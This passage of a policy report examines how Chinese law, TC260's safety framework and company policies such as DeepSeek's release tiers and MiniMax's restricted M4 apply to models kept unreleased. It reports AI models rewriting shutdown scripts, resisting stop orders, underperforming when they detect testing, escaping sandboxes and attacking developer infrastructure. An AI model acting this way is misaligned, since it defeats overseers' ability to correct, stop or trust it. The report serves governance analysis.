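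How the controls would work is better evidence of their aim than how people describe them. A foreign criminal doesn't need a model's weights to misuse it, because online access can be enough. If the main aim were to reduce misuse, the draft would probably limit who abroad can use a restricted model through an API, but it sets no such limits. This choice is partly defensible, because a developer can monitor its API customers and cut them off but can't recall weights it has handed over. By the same reasoning, though, open-source release would call for the most caution, and the draft offers it an automatic licence.

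The open-source exception lets companies publish China's best technology after a quick report, which is also hard to reconcile with the other explanation, that the government only wants to keep that technology at home. Chinese officials evidently also want foreign developers to build on Chinese models. The draft makes most sense as a way to see what is leaving the country and block a few sensitive transfers, while keeping the option of tightening the rules later.

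Protecting national assets is the stronger motive overall, but the export controls also reduce risk somewhat, because restricting copies abroad leaves thieves fewer places to steal the weights from. For a model that stays in China, the controls do almost nothing about an engineer who misuses it, an agent that escapes or a flaw that passes to its successor. They might slightly increase the number of non-public models if developers respond by keeping their strongest systems in China. Neither the export rules nor the generative AI rules would cover such a model as long as only the company's staff used it.

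### Unpublished instructions to companies

The July talks became public because reporters found out about them. Officials may have given other developers instructions that nobody has reported. The new registration rule allows for this, because it lets MOFCOM require registration "by notice or other means" in situations beyond the three it lists. A notice to a single company might never appear on the ministry's website.

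The lack of a public record is stronger evidence against some kinds of oversight than others. A private request to one laboratory, such as asking it to delay a foreign partnership, could easily stay secret. A standing programme to test every frontier model before internal use would involve many companies, outside experts and repeated decisions. Two major news organisations learned of the export talks while they were still under way, even though only a few companies were involved. A testing programme would be much larger, so it would probably have left some trace by now, although one run by state security bodies under secrecy rules might not have.

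Private contact between officials and a developer is also not enough to establish that a model is overseen. The reported talks were about foreign access, so they don't show that anyone examined how the models behaved or how well the companies had secured them. An instruction to Alibaba might not reach a smaller developer that wasn't part of the discussion. Reports of such contact are a reason to be less confident that the government is unaware of a specific model. Counting that model as overseen would require knowing at least which authority was involved, what it asked the developer to do and whether it checked the result.

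## Following official safety guidance during development

Chinese officials also publish safety advice for developers, and some of it applies before a model has any users. The main text is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee prepared the text with research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology support centre.

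The framework isn't binding, but it discusses dangers the filing tests don't cover, such as models that deceive their testers or break out of a test environment.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) separated risks in the technology itself from risks in how people use it. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. It proposed only modest measures against this, mainly emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors.

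Two of TC260's policy proposals would matter more for an unreleased model. The first was to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, and to require safety protection throughout their life, including research and development. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and no binding rule has since required a developer to register a model because of its computing power. The second proposal was a mechanism for developers and service providers to report threats and share information about them.

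Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 life-cycle measures, including the ability to return to an earlier version during development.

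Version 3.0 focuses on AI agents. In a state television interview that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that since late 2025 models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. The new version therefore lists agents and robots as separate sources of risk and has an appendix on managing agents.

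### Loss of control and AI that improves itself

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. It describes reports of models that changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The passage names no company, but this last case closely resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

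The framework describes these dangers more directly than any of the binding AI rules covered so far. It also lists theft of model weights and hijacking of training runs among the risks to computing facilities.

TC260 also complains that developers of closed models, whose weights are kept private, design the safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders find these mechanisms hard to audit. It seems to have commercial products in mind, but the complaint applies even more to in-house models, which outsiders can't even query.

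The preface to the framework, which comes from a body that works under the CAC, says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will outrun human foresight and control. But the preface doesn't recommend any action by developers, such as limiting how much of their research a model may carry out or telling anyone when a model starts training its successor.

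The principles that follow say AI must always remain under human control, and call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep it there. They also call for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk, which implies that TC260 doesn't think adequate guidelines exist yet.

### Advice for research and development

Section 5.1 of version 3.0 contains safety guidelines for the research and development of models and algorithms. It takes up about two pages of the Chinese text, and separate sections cover deployment, operation and use. The official advice to companies therefore begins before launch.

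Version 1.0 grouped its advice by audience, and its list for developers gives a good idea of what TC260 expects at this stage.

| Advice to developers in version 1.0 | Relevance to a model that stays inside the company |
|---|---|
| Consider ethics from the planning stage, through internal discussion, expert evaluation and ethics review | Applies before training, and overlaps with the binding ethics rules |
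| Use data from clear, lawful sources and protect personal information | Applies during training, and is partly a legal duty already |
| Secure the training environment | Applies from the first day, and makes theft harder |
| Look for bias and use reliable alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended) | Applies during training |
| Judge whether the product is ready for the laws and risks of its target market | Of little use for a model with no market |
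| Keep track of versions and datasets, and make sure commercial versions can go back to an earlier one | Version records help, but the second half concerns commercial products |
| Run regular safety tests with defined aims and varied test data | Applies before staff start using the model |
| Set clear test methods, including simulations in an isolated environment | Applies, especially to agents |
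| Assess how well the product withstands interference, and tell service providers and users its limits | Applies if the company treats its own staff as users |
| Write detailed test reports with plans for improvement | Applies, but the report can stay in the company |

TC260 has revised the framework twice since then, so a developer should follow the current section 5.1, whose wording may differ from this list.

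Version 1.0 also advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This advice suits non-public models well because a thief who copies the weights can remove a model's refusals fairly easily but can't so easily add knowledge that the model never had. The protection is incomplete, because a very capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

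The 2024 list is weak because it sets no standard for passing. Suppose the Hangzhou company from the earlier examples tests its new model in March and finds that the model sometimes tries to get around its isolation. The company writes a detailed report and an improvement plan, then gives the model to 3,000 engineers in April as scheduled. The company designed the test, judged the result and kept the report itself, and it has arguably followed the testing advice in full.

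### Grading the risk of a model with few users

Under the framework, developers and officials should grade risks and match their response to the grade. Version 3.0 lists three factors to consider: the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Appendix 1 covers the grading principles.

The framework includes intelligence as a factor, which is an improvement on the filing rules because they don't consider capability. A developer that applied the framework seriously would have to ask how capable its unreleased model was.

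Including scale in the rating can understate the risk of such a model. Suppose the Hangzhou company's public chatbot has 50 million users and its stronger in-house model has 3,000. The in-house model scores higher on intelligence but far lower on scale, and its setting, "software development", sounds harmless. A company that weighted the three factors equally could rate the more dangerous system as the lower risk.

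It could avoid this mistake by counting what the model does instead of how many people use it. Three thousand engineers might run tens of thousands of agents at once, some with permission to change training code. That is large-scale use, and errors there can spread to later models. The three factors allow this reading but don't require it, and none of them is a fixed amount of computing power or a score on a hacking test.

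### Agents working inside the company

The agent guidance in Appendix 2 is about nine pages long in Chinese, more than four times the length of the research and development guidelines. The framework's main text sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals or imitates an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands the task, drifts from it or has its goal hijacked.
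- **Tools:** an outside service that the agent calls is malicious or returns contaminated data.
- **Memory:** the agent stores false, corrupted or sensitive information and relies on it later.

None of these depends on the agent having customers. An in-house agent that uses an engineer's full credentials to fix a small bug already has more access than it needs. If it also remembers a false lesson from that task, it could repeat the error while editing the code that trains the next model.

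TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form hostile intentions and carry out a cyberattack without anyone asking it to. The framework links this danger to weak limits on the model's behaviour, weak isolation and weak real-time monitoring. A developer controls all three inside its own company, so the warning is at least as useful to its research staff as to a customer.

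The framework has no separate section on internal deployment. Its deployment and operation guidelines are for "AI applications", which in ordinary language includes a coding agent used by 3,000 engineers. A careful company would follow those guidelines for in-house agents too, but a less careful one could apply only section 5.1 during training and not look at the rest until the public launch.

### The regulatory sandbox

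A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which officials let a company try something new under relaxed or adapted rules. The framework also uses "sandbox" for a separate, technical measure that confines an AI agent to an isolated computer.

Section 4.3 of the framework's version 3.0 calls for a flexible, dynamic and controllable sandbox system. Under its first principle, such arrangements are meant to leave room for errors in new technologies and their correction, while officials act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.

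Officials could see a model in a sandbox months before they would see it through filing. They might watch an agent work on realistic tasks and learn much more than they would from its answers to a questionnaire. But companies join a sandbox mainly to get relief from rules, and the generative AI rules already exempt in-house models, so the Hangzhou company would gain little by inviting officials to watch its engineers. It might be more interested in joining once it wanted to admit thousands of outside testers, since that could count as serving the public.

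### Outside testing and reports to the state

In an interview with state television, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described a system of checks that combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carries the interview.

According to the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Developers need all three kinds of test before launch, so the lack of regular professional testing directly affects unreleased models.

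Even a complete testing system would be hard to apply to a secret model. A third party can't verify a model unless the company provides access, and a regulator can't spot-check one it doesn't know about. The framework also can't create a legal duty to report the model.

For a model that only the developer's staff use, Chinese law and guidance together come to this:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
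| Ethics review of research within the scope of the ethics rules | Required by the 2023 and 2026 ethics measures |
| Basic network and data security | Required by the Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law |
| Reporting a serious network incident | Required once the harm is large enough |
| Safety measures during research and development | Advised |
| Managing the risks of agents | Advised |
| Verification by an outside tester | Encouraged by officials, but not a legal duty |
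| Entering a regulatory sandbox | Encouraged by the framework, but not a legal duty |
| AI that speeds up its own development | Named as a concern in the preface |
| Guidelines on catastrophic risk | Named as a subject for research |
| Telling the state about a new model or its internal deployment | No general legal duty |

Everything in the required rows comes from laws and rules outside the framework.

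### How advice acquires force

Although the framework isn't mandatory, Wen described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. A company that follows it may also earn more trust from customers. Both incentives are weaker for an in-house model, which neither regulators nor customers can see, than for a public product. The framework would probably matter most after an accident, when officials could ask why the developer had ignored published advice about what went wrong.

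Advice can also become a standard, as TC260's filing tests did in 2025. But the national standard dropped the earlier document's warning about extreme dangers. If version 3.0 becomes a standard, its parts about deception and escape could be dropped too.

Enforcement has so far focused on rules that already bind companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 and attributes this to the labelling of AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

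### Standards and tests in preparation

China is preparing a broad set of safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports. This plan, which became known in early November 2026, is the most relevant one for non-public models. The reports present the standards as a response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. Officials also spoke of legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms.

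AiSeek found no timetable for the standards and no indication of how many are planned. It is also unclear whether they will be mandatory, which matters more than their number. A recommended standard for development would be a more detailed version of section 5.1. A mandatory one could give officials their first general technical requirements for a model in training, but they would still need a way to find out about the training.

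Work on agents is further along but still at the planning stage. TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. AI Safety in China describes a report that proposes eight agent standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years, including standards on security testing, collaboration between agents and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework for agents will probably come first.

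The agent report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene. Both measures would suit an in-house research agent well, if the eventual standards cover systems with no outside customers.

TC260's emergency-response guidelines have been available since September 2025. But they are a "practice guide", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as practical implementation guidance rather than binding regulation, so a laboratory doesn't have to follow them in its internal tests.

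The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry (MIIT), has a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Its topics have included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to the concern about loss of control. But as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out, the update CAICT published in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. All fifteen models in the results ChinAI discusses had hallucination rates above 10%.

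CAICT may have tested for power-seeking and kept the results private. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, so the benchmark's existence is poor evidence that anyone has checked a particular model for dangerous behaviour. Developers also have no legal duty to submit unreleased models to the benchmark.

### Binding rules to come, or growth first

There are good reasons to treat the framework as a preview of law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0 a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and said it could foreshadow standards and possibly regulation. The November plan fits that expectation. Scholars have also drafted possible AI laws. Legal 500 reports that one draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated regulator, special duties for foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies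 build products) and licences for high-risk activities.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow down. But the channel gives Chinese officials a practical reason to want reports on internal models, because they can't warn the US about an accident in a Chinese laboratory unless the laboratory tells them first.

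The framework itself supports putting growth first, since it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". When Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the leading countries pace frontier development together, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies.

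Loss of control has also ranked fairly low among Chinese advisers' priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking predates the incidents of summer 2026, and version 3.0 gives the danger more weight.

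Rejecting an American pause doesn't rule out domestic safety rules, since a government can want both faster progress and tighter control of accidents. Rules for agents in public products seem likely within a few years, because the standards work has begun and the CAC already reviews such products. Binding rules for models in training or internal use are much less certain, because they would slow the research that the framework puts first and require officials to inspect systems they have no routine way of finding.

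## How Chinese developers decide what to release

A developer's own policy matters more for an unreleased model than for a public chatbot, because officials review the chatbot before launch but may never see the unreleased model. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for models that anyone can download, published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks. The policy sets conditions for releasing a model, but detailed press accounts of the policy describe no similar conditions for training a model or using it internally.

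### DeepSeek's policy step by step

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses each risk separately for its two release channels, open weights and online services (its website and API). According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, approval for one channel doesn't carry over to the other.

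DeepSeek treats online access and downloadable weights separately because it can filter an online model's inputs and outputs, but those filters stay on its servers when someone downloads the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must therefore test a model without the filters before publishing its weights.

The fullest account, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes an assessment with these steps:

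1. Evaluators find out what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough.
2. They compare the model with other developers' models and assign it a tier, from L1 to L3, in each risk area.
3. If it is L2 or L3 in any area, they analyse how close it comes to a "red line", meaning a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.
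4. They estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release would add to existing risks, both by itself and cumulatively.
5. DeepSeek decides whether to go ahead, and needs its ethics committee's approval to publish the weights of an L2 or L3 model.

The distinction between ability and tendency in the first step matters most for loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cites an example from DeepSeek's policy, which distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to from one that is inclined to.

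| Tier in one risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after download), consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
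| L3 | At or above the level of the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and committee approval |

The conditions for online services are looser. DeepSeek could offer an L3 model through its API without publishing the weights, provided it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The tiers rate a model relative to its competitors, not against a fixed level of danger. If a rival published an open-weight model that was excellent at hacking, DeepSeek's next model could move from L2 to L1 without changing. A sensible argument for this is that criminals could already download the rival's model, so DeepSeek's would add little risk. But if several developers reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Recording the cumulative risk partly addresses this problem, but DeepSeek has set no limit on the total.

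### One model through the tiers

A test of an existing model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, gives some idea of how the tiers would work. DeepSeek commissioned the test from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, with and without guardrails (the filters around a model).

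V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas of dangerous ability. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It would therefore probably be rated L1 in all four of DeepSeek's risk areas, and DeepSeek could publish its weights under the ordinary procedure.

An L1 model can still be harmful, however. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant tests, compared with 12% with guardrails. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia itself warns that a less capable model isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

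Suppose DeepSeek's next model is still L1 for manipulation and for chemical and biological risks, but matches the best open-weight model on loss of control and the best closed model at hacking. It would be L2 for loss of control and L3 for hacking. DeepSeek classifies each area separately rather than averaging them, so what it does with the weights would depend on the hacking result.

The evaluators would then need a red line for hacking. Suppose they choose the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help, and the model can break into small networks but not the well-defended one. The committee would have to decide whether this failure leaves a large enough safety margin. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement here and has no fixed numerical limits. A cautious committee might worry that the same model would succeed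 next month with better tools.

If the committee refused, DeepSeek could still sell filtered access through its API. It could also change the model and try again. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists possible responses to an unacceptable risk, including pausing the release, switching to another version and removing dangerous capabilities.

### A policy on release

According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek says it wants to identify, measure and reduce systemic risks over a model's "whole life cycle", which would include training and internal use as well as release.

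But the decisions that 程 describes all concern release. The policy applies to open weights and online services, DeepSeek assigns a tier to each "candidate release", and it does not proceed with a release if the risk is unacceptable. No test result would oblige the company to stop a training run or prevent its own staff from using a model. A research prototype that DeepSeek never planned to publish might not get a tier, so Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* could give the wrong impression by describing the tiers as applying to "unreleased models".

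Some parts of the policy apply earlier. DeepSeek promises to check where its training data comes from, filter that data and train the model to behave safely. It also promises to protect its models and infrastructure against unauthorised access and the theft of weights, which is useful as soon as the first weights exist. But 程 mentions no specific security measures, so it is hard to tell whether the protection would stop a foreign intelligence service or only a careless employee.

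DeepSeek published only a summary, and its full internal rules may go further. But if it had promised to stop dangerous training runs, it would have had good reason to say so, because its American competitors were publicising similar steps at the time. 刘 reports that OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January. The accounts of DeepSeek's summary include nothing comparable, which is fairly good evidence that the policy restricts only release.

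### The committee that approves a release

DeepSeek also disclosed that its AI science and technology ethics committee supervises the policy. Chinese ethics rules already require AI developers to have such a committee, at least for sensitive research.

The committee has at least seven members, which is the legal minimum, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and Yicai Global reports that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. The ethics rules require some members to come from outside the organisation, and an expert who attends when invited isn't obviously a member. DeepSeek may have permanent outside members whom it didn't mention, but the published description doesn't show that the committee meets this requirement.

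The committee also acts at a different stage under the policy than under the law. The ethics rules call for approval before a covered project starts, whereas the policy involves the committee when DeepSeek wants to publish weights. One committee could do both jobs. If DeepSeek's does, its earlier decision matters far more for a model that stays inside the company, but the release policy doesn't cover that decision.

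According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But both sides are represented on the committee, where the product and operations teams have seats. If the committee follows the two-thirds voting rule in the ethics measures, any three of its seven members could block a release, including the safety, legal and policy members acting together.

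### The voluntary commitments behind the policy

DeepSeek had made broader promises two years earlier, in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments did not set a level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back, and there was no legal penalty for breaking them.

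The idea of red lines comes from a separate document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its first version in July 2025. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. Beyond the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

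DeepSeek's policy draws on the red-line categories in version 2.0 of that framework, but seems to adopt only part of it. The 2025 version discussed suspending development, which would affect a model in training, while DeepSeek applies its red lines to the decision to release. DeepSeek's policy also has no clear equivalent of the yellow line, since L2 and L3 depend on what other companies' models can do. A model could approach a red line and still be L1 if a more dangerous open-weight model already existed.

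The framework is also voluntary, so DeepSeek could choose which parts to adopt. The result is still an improvement on the 2024 commitments, because outsiders can now compare a published procedure with what the company does.

### MiniMax M4 and its restricted abilities

MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, launched its flagship model M4 in early December 2026. It gave the public a version with some abilities restricted and said it would provide those abilities separately to a limited number of "compliant" research institutions in China. The fuller version is therefore not public, although a product with the same name is.

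*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that while training and testing M4, MiniMax found that the model broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. M4 also found and fixed serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It could combine several weaknesses to escape from a sandbox, gain greater privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company responded by strengthening its internal security.

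This is the closest Chinese parallel to the American incidents of summer 2026. It is unclear whether M4 got loose on the company's network or only showed in a controlled exercise that it could. A claim to have broken encryption is good advertising, and a state newspaper has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. But a company gains little by announcing that its infrastructure was vulnerable, so that part of the account is more believable.

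The danger to MiniMax's network arose during training and testing, when the public had no access to the model. Strengthening the network addressed this danger, but restricting the later public version did not. A developer that followed only a release policy like DeepSeek's could have missed the problem until it was preparing to launch.

How much MiniMax's restriction reduces misuse by outsiders depends on how the company implemented it. If it trained M4 to lack certain abilities, downloaded copies would largely lack them too, although further training might restore some. If it relied on filters, anyone running the weights on their own computers could bypass them. Ma doesn't specify the method or name the restricted abilities, though hacking and codebreaking are the obvious candidates.

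The fuller version for research institutions might never go through filing, because the Interim Measures probably don't cover one organisation supplying a model to another for research. "Compliant" suggests that MiniMax will check its partners, but Ma's report doesn't make clear who decides which institutions qualify, what they may do with the model or whether anyone inspects them afterwards. Keeping the partners in China avoids sending the model abroad, but it also prevents foreign safety researchers from testing the version they would most want to examine.

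### What other developers have done

Several other companies tightened their rules in 2026, though much less is known about how. Z.ai reportedly released GLM-5.3 in stages. Releasing a model in stages can reveal problems before people have downloaded the weights, while the developer can still change its plans.

Ma also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse of their models, but does not include ByteDance among them. Misuse restrictions usually apply to customers, for instance by refusing certain requests or closing suspicious accounts, so they have little effect on a company's own engineers.

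These companies have published few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine included ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

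| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The release count probably makes the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is. It averages about 95 releases per company, so many of them must have been small models or minor variants that posed little additional risk. The number of results available by launch, nine, is more informative, because later results can't help anyone outside the company judge whether to release the model.

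Companies may also test models without publishing the results. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, contrasted Chinese companies' discretion with the American practice of publishing risk reports, which also helps companies raise money. Unpublished tests may make a model safer, but regulators and customers can't use them to check whether the company acted on what it found.

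### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek now promises to publish a description of the model, called a model card, with every general-purpose release. According to 程, the card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas tested, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek releases a general-purpose model without one, anyone can see that it broke its promise.

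| DeepSeek's promise | How far an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a model card for each release | Fully, once the model is out |
| Test open-weight models without service filters | The card can report results, and others can repeat the tests after download |
| Put the model in the right tier | Partly, by testing it against public models |
| Keep a safety margin below the red line | Poorly, since DeepSeek records the margin internally and hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis |
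| Keep evaluators independent of release teams | Hardly at all without access to the company |
| Protect the weights against theft | Hardly at all, unless a theft becomes public |

DeepSeek's promises are harder to check for more dangerous models. Outsiders can compare an L1 model's weights with those of other open models, but the decision on an L3 model depends on a safety margin that may be visible only to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek keeps the weights private and offers no online service, there may be no model card and nothing for outsiders to test.

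Concordia AI's work shows how useful outside testing can be when a model is accessible. Concordia designed and ran the tests of V4 Pro 0813 itself. DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance, so it didn't depend on the result. The report includes some unflattering numbers, such as the 40% shutdown figure, which makes its independence more credible. Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models from different developers, using standard tests and simulated attacks.

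The tests have limits even for a public model. Concordia AI used an API, which let it send requests and read the answers but not study the model's internal workings. The model often recognised that it was being tested, including on a standard test of resistance to shutdown. Concordia AI therefore advises caution with those results, since the model might behave differently in real work. The model also tended to look for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

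DeepSeek chose which model to submit, so if it had a stronger one in-house, Concordia's report would not cover that model's abilities. The monitoring platform likewise covers only models that Concordia can access. No technical obstacle prevents DeepSeek from giving Concordia access to an unreleased model on the same terms, under which DeepSeek has no right to change the findings. It could ask Concordia to keep sensitive details confidential.

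### Withholding a model from the public

Holding back a dangerous model reduces some risks, because criminals can't download it and a company can correct a mistake much more easily when it controls every copy. The benefit is greatest when the model would otherwise have been released with open weights. DeepSeek's separate assessment of open weights is therefore an improvement on treating every launch alike, provided the company is willing to refuse a profitable release. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether developers will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

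But a company that withholds a model can still use it internally. Suppose the imaginary Hangzhou company from earlier sections (which isn't DeepSeek) adopts DeepSeek's policy. Its new model turns out to be L3 for hacking, and the committee refuses to publish the weights. The company's 3,000 engineers can keep using the unrestricted version the next day, and so can the agents helping to train the model's successor.

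The refusal might increase internal use. A company that can't sell a model has more reason to recover the cost of training by using it for research. The gap between its private and public models would then grow, and outsiders would know less about its most capable system. A thief would also gain more from stealing the withheld weights than weights that everyone could already download.

Tests without guardrails are especially relevant to internal use, because engineers often work with a model that has few filters. The 40% shutdown result may therefore be a better guide to internal use than the 12% one. DeepSeek's policy requires such tests for models it wants to publish as open weights, but the published conditions don't clearly require them for models it decides from the start to keep in-house or offer only online. DeepSeek could therefore skip the test that reveals most about how such a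 model might behave on the company's own network.

Of DeepSeek's possible responses to an unacceptable risk, only removing dangerous abilities changes the model itself. Even that protects the company only if it stops using the original. If it keeps the original for research and releases a weaker copy, as MiniMax is doing with M4, the public is safer from misuse, but the stronger version is just as likely to escape, be stolen or pass a flaw to its successor.

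## Designing oversight for models that stay unreleased

Regulators overseeing a model before release need separate powers to decide which models are covered, find out that they exist, test them, protect the weights from theft, limit what the models do inside the company, receive reports of accidents, verify what the developer reports, and stop the work if it becomes too dangerous. Chinese ministries could gain some of these powers by amending their existing rules. The rest would need a State Council regulation or a new statute, and Chinese scholars have drafted several such statutes.

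### The legislative position in late 2026

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the planning commission's innovation department, repeated the commission's July promise to speed up work on one.

Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and amendments to 15 existing laws. The committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

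Chinese commentators disagree about whether China should pass a general AI law soon. AI Safety in China describes two articles in state media in April 2026 that called such a law premature and too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two legal scholars favour rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. Their priorities for the next three to five years include improving algorithm registration and security assessment and, when appropriate, moving both into higher-level law. Oversight of unreleased models would therefore probably have to start with existing rules.

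### Draft laws that would cover development

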